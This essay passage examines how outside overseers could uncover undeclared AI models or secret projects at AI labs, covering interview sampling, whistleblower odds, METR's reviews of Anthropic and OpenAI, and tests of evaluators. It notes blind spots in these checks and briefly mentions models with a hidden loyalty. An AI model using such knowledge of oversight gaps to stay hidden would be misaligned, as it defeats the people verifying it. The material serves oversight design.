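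Interviewing employees at random is a poor way to find a small project. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 3,000 employees know about it. An overseer who interviews 15 people at random has only a 14% chance of meeting anyone who knows, and that person still has to be willing to talk. Choosing people by their jobs would be better. If a team of 20 runs the lab's computers and five of them know about the project, interviewing six of the 20 at random gives an 87% chance of meeting at least one who knows.

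That person may not tell the truth. Baker and colleagues include interviews among their six main ways to verify compliance because interviews are simple and have precedents, but they are unsure how effective interviews are, since that depends on how well people can lie. Better lie-detection technology might help, though they warn that governments or companies could abuse it. An overseer can get some of the benefit of lie detection by separately asking several people the same factual questions, such as which models they used last month and who approved a certain job, and comparing their answers.

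### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower comes forward without being asked, so the overseer does not have to choose the right person to interview. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the methods closest to being ready, because the programmes need no new technology. They have in mind narrow reports that are not made public. For example, an employee could tell an authorised overseer that an undeclared model exists without revealing to anyone else how it works.

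How well whistleblowing works depends largely on how many people know about a hidden project and how loyal they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it each year. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is about 98%. If five people know, it is about 10%, and probably lower in practice, because whoever runs a small secret project will choose people they trust. Whistleblowers are therefore most likely to expose large training runs, which compute accounting is also best at finding, and less likely to expose a modified copy of a model or a model with a hidden loyalty.

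Fewer people may need to know about a hidden project as AI does more of the work. The Indian Express reports that people still direct research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant, but that METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more independently. If a few people and many AI agents can do what once took a department, an overseer should expect fewer tips and rely more on records of who uses the models.

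A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. During the 2025 review, METR asked whether any employee had raised concerns about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage. But METR heard this from the company, and an employee who distrusted its internal channel would not have used it. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff there also have more reason to hesitate before speaking to outsiders.

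Overseers also need a way to check what a whistleblower tells them, because the employee may be mistaken, hold a grudge, or have seen part of an ordinary confidential project. A useful tip is specific enough to test. For example, the whistleblower might name a group of servers and a week in which they ran the undisclosed model. Overseers then need the right to examine those servers before anyone can remove evidence.

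### METR's 2025 admission and later progress

METR said that in its 2025 review it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its own methods would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which were central to its conclusion. There is no sign that Anthropic gamed the review, but METR's methods would probably not have detected it.

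The November 2026 assessment went much further. METR interviewed more people and received data that it could compare across several sources. According to thezvi, the data included staff numbers, which people were credited with progress, spending on AI agents, and the number of code changes. If spending on agents had doubled without a declared project to explain it, or a large team had worked for months without producing anything, METR could have asked why.

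But METR was measuring the pace of Anthropic's research, not searching for hidden projects. Its analysis used internal data that the company provided, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The interviews excluded sensitive subjects, which would probably include any secret project.

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October could be a bigger improvement, because METR's staff can now look through many of the company's systems themselves. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. But a model hidden from the company's own risk assessment teams would probably stay hidden from METR too.

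OpenAI's agreements help less, because they confine the assessors to selected models and training runs. thezvi reports that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, which might have led it to models not on any list. thezvi also reports that Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the tasks OpenAI has announced includes checking that its list of models is complete.

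No outside evaluator appears to have publicly reported finding a model that a lab had hidden from it. This could mean that labs have hidden nothing, or that evaluators would not have noticed. A test could help show which. Baker and colleagues recommend that experts try to defeat verification methods before anyone relies on them, and a lab could have its overseers tested in a similar way. A third party would choose ten harmless projects, have a few lab employees run them without telling the evaluators, and count how many the evaluators found. If the lab chose the projects, it could pick ones that were easy to find. If the evaluators found none of the ten, readers would know to give little weight to a report that they had seen no sign of an undisclosed model, even if the report was truthful.
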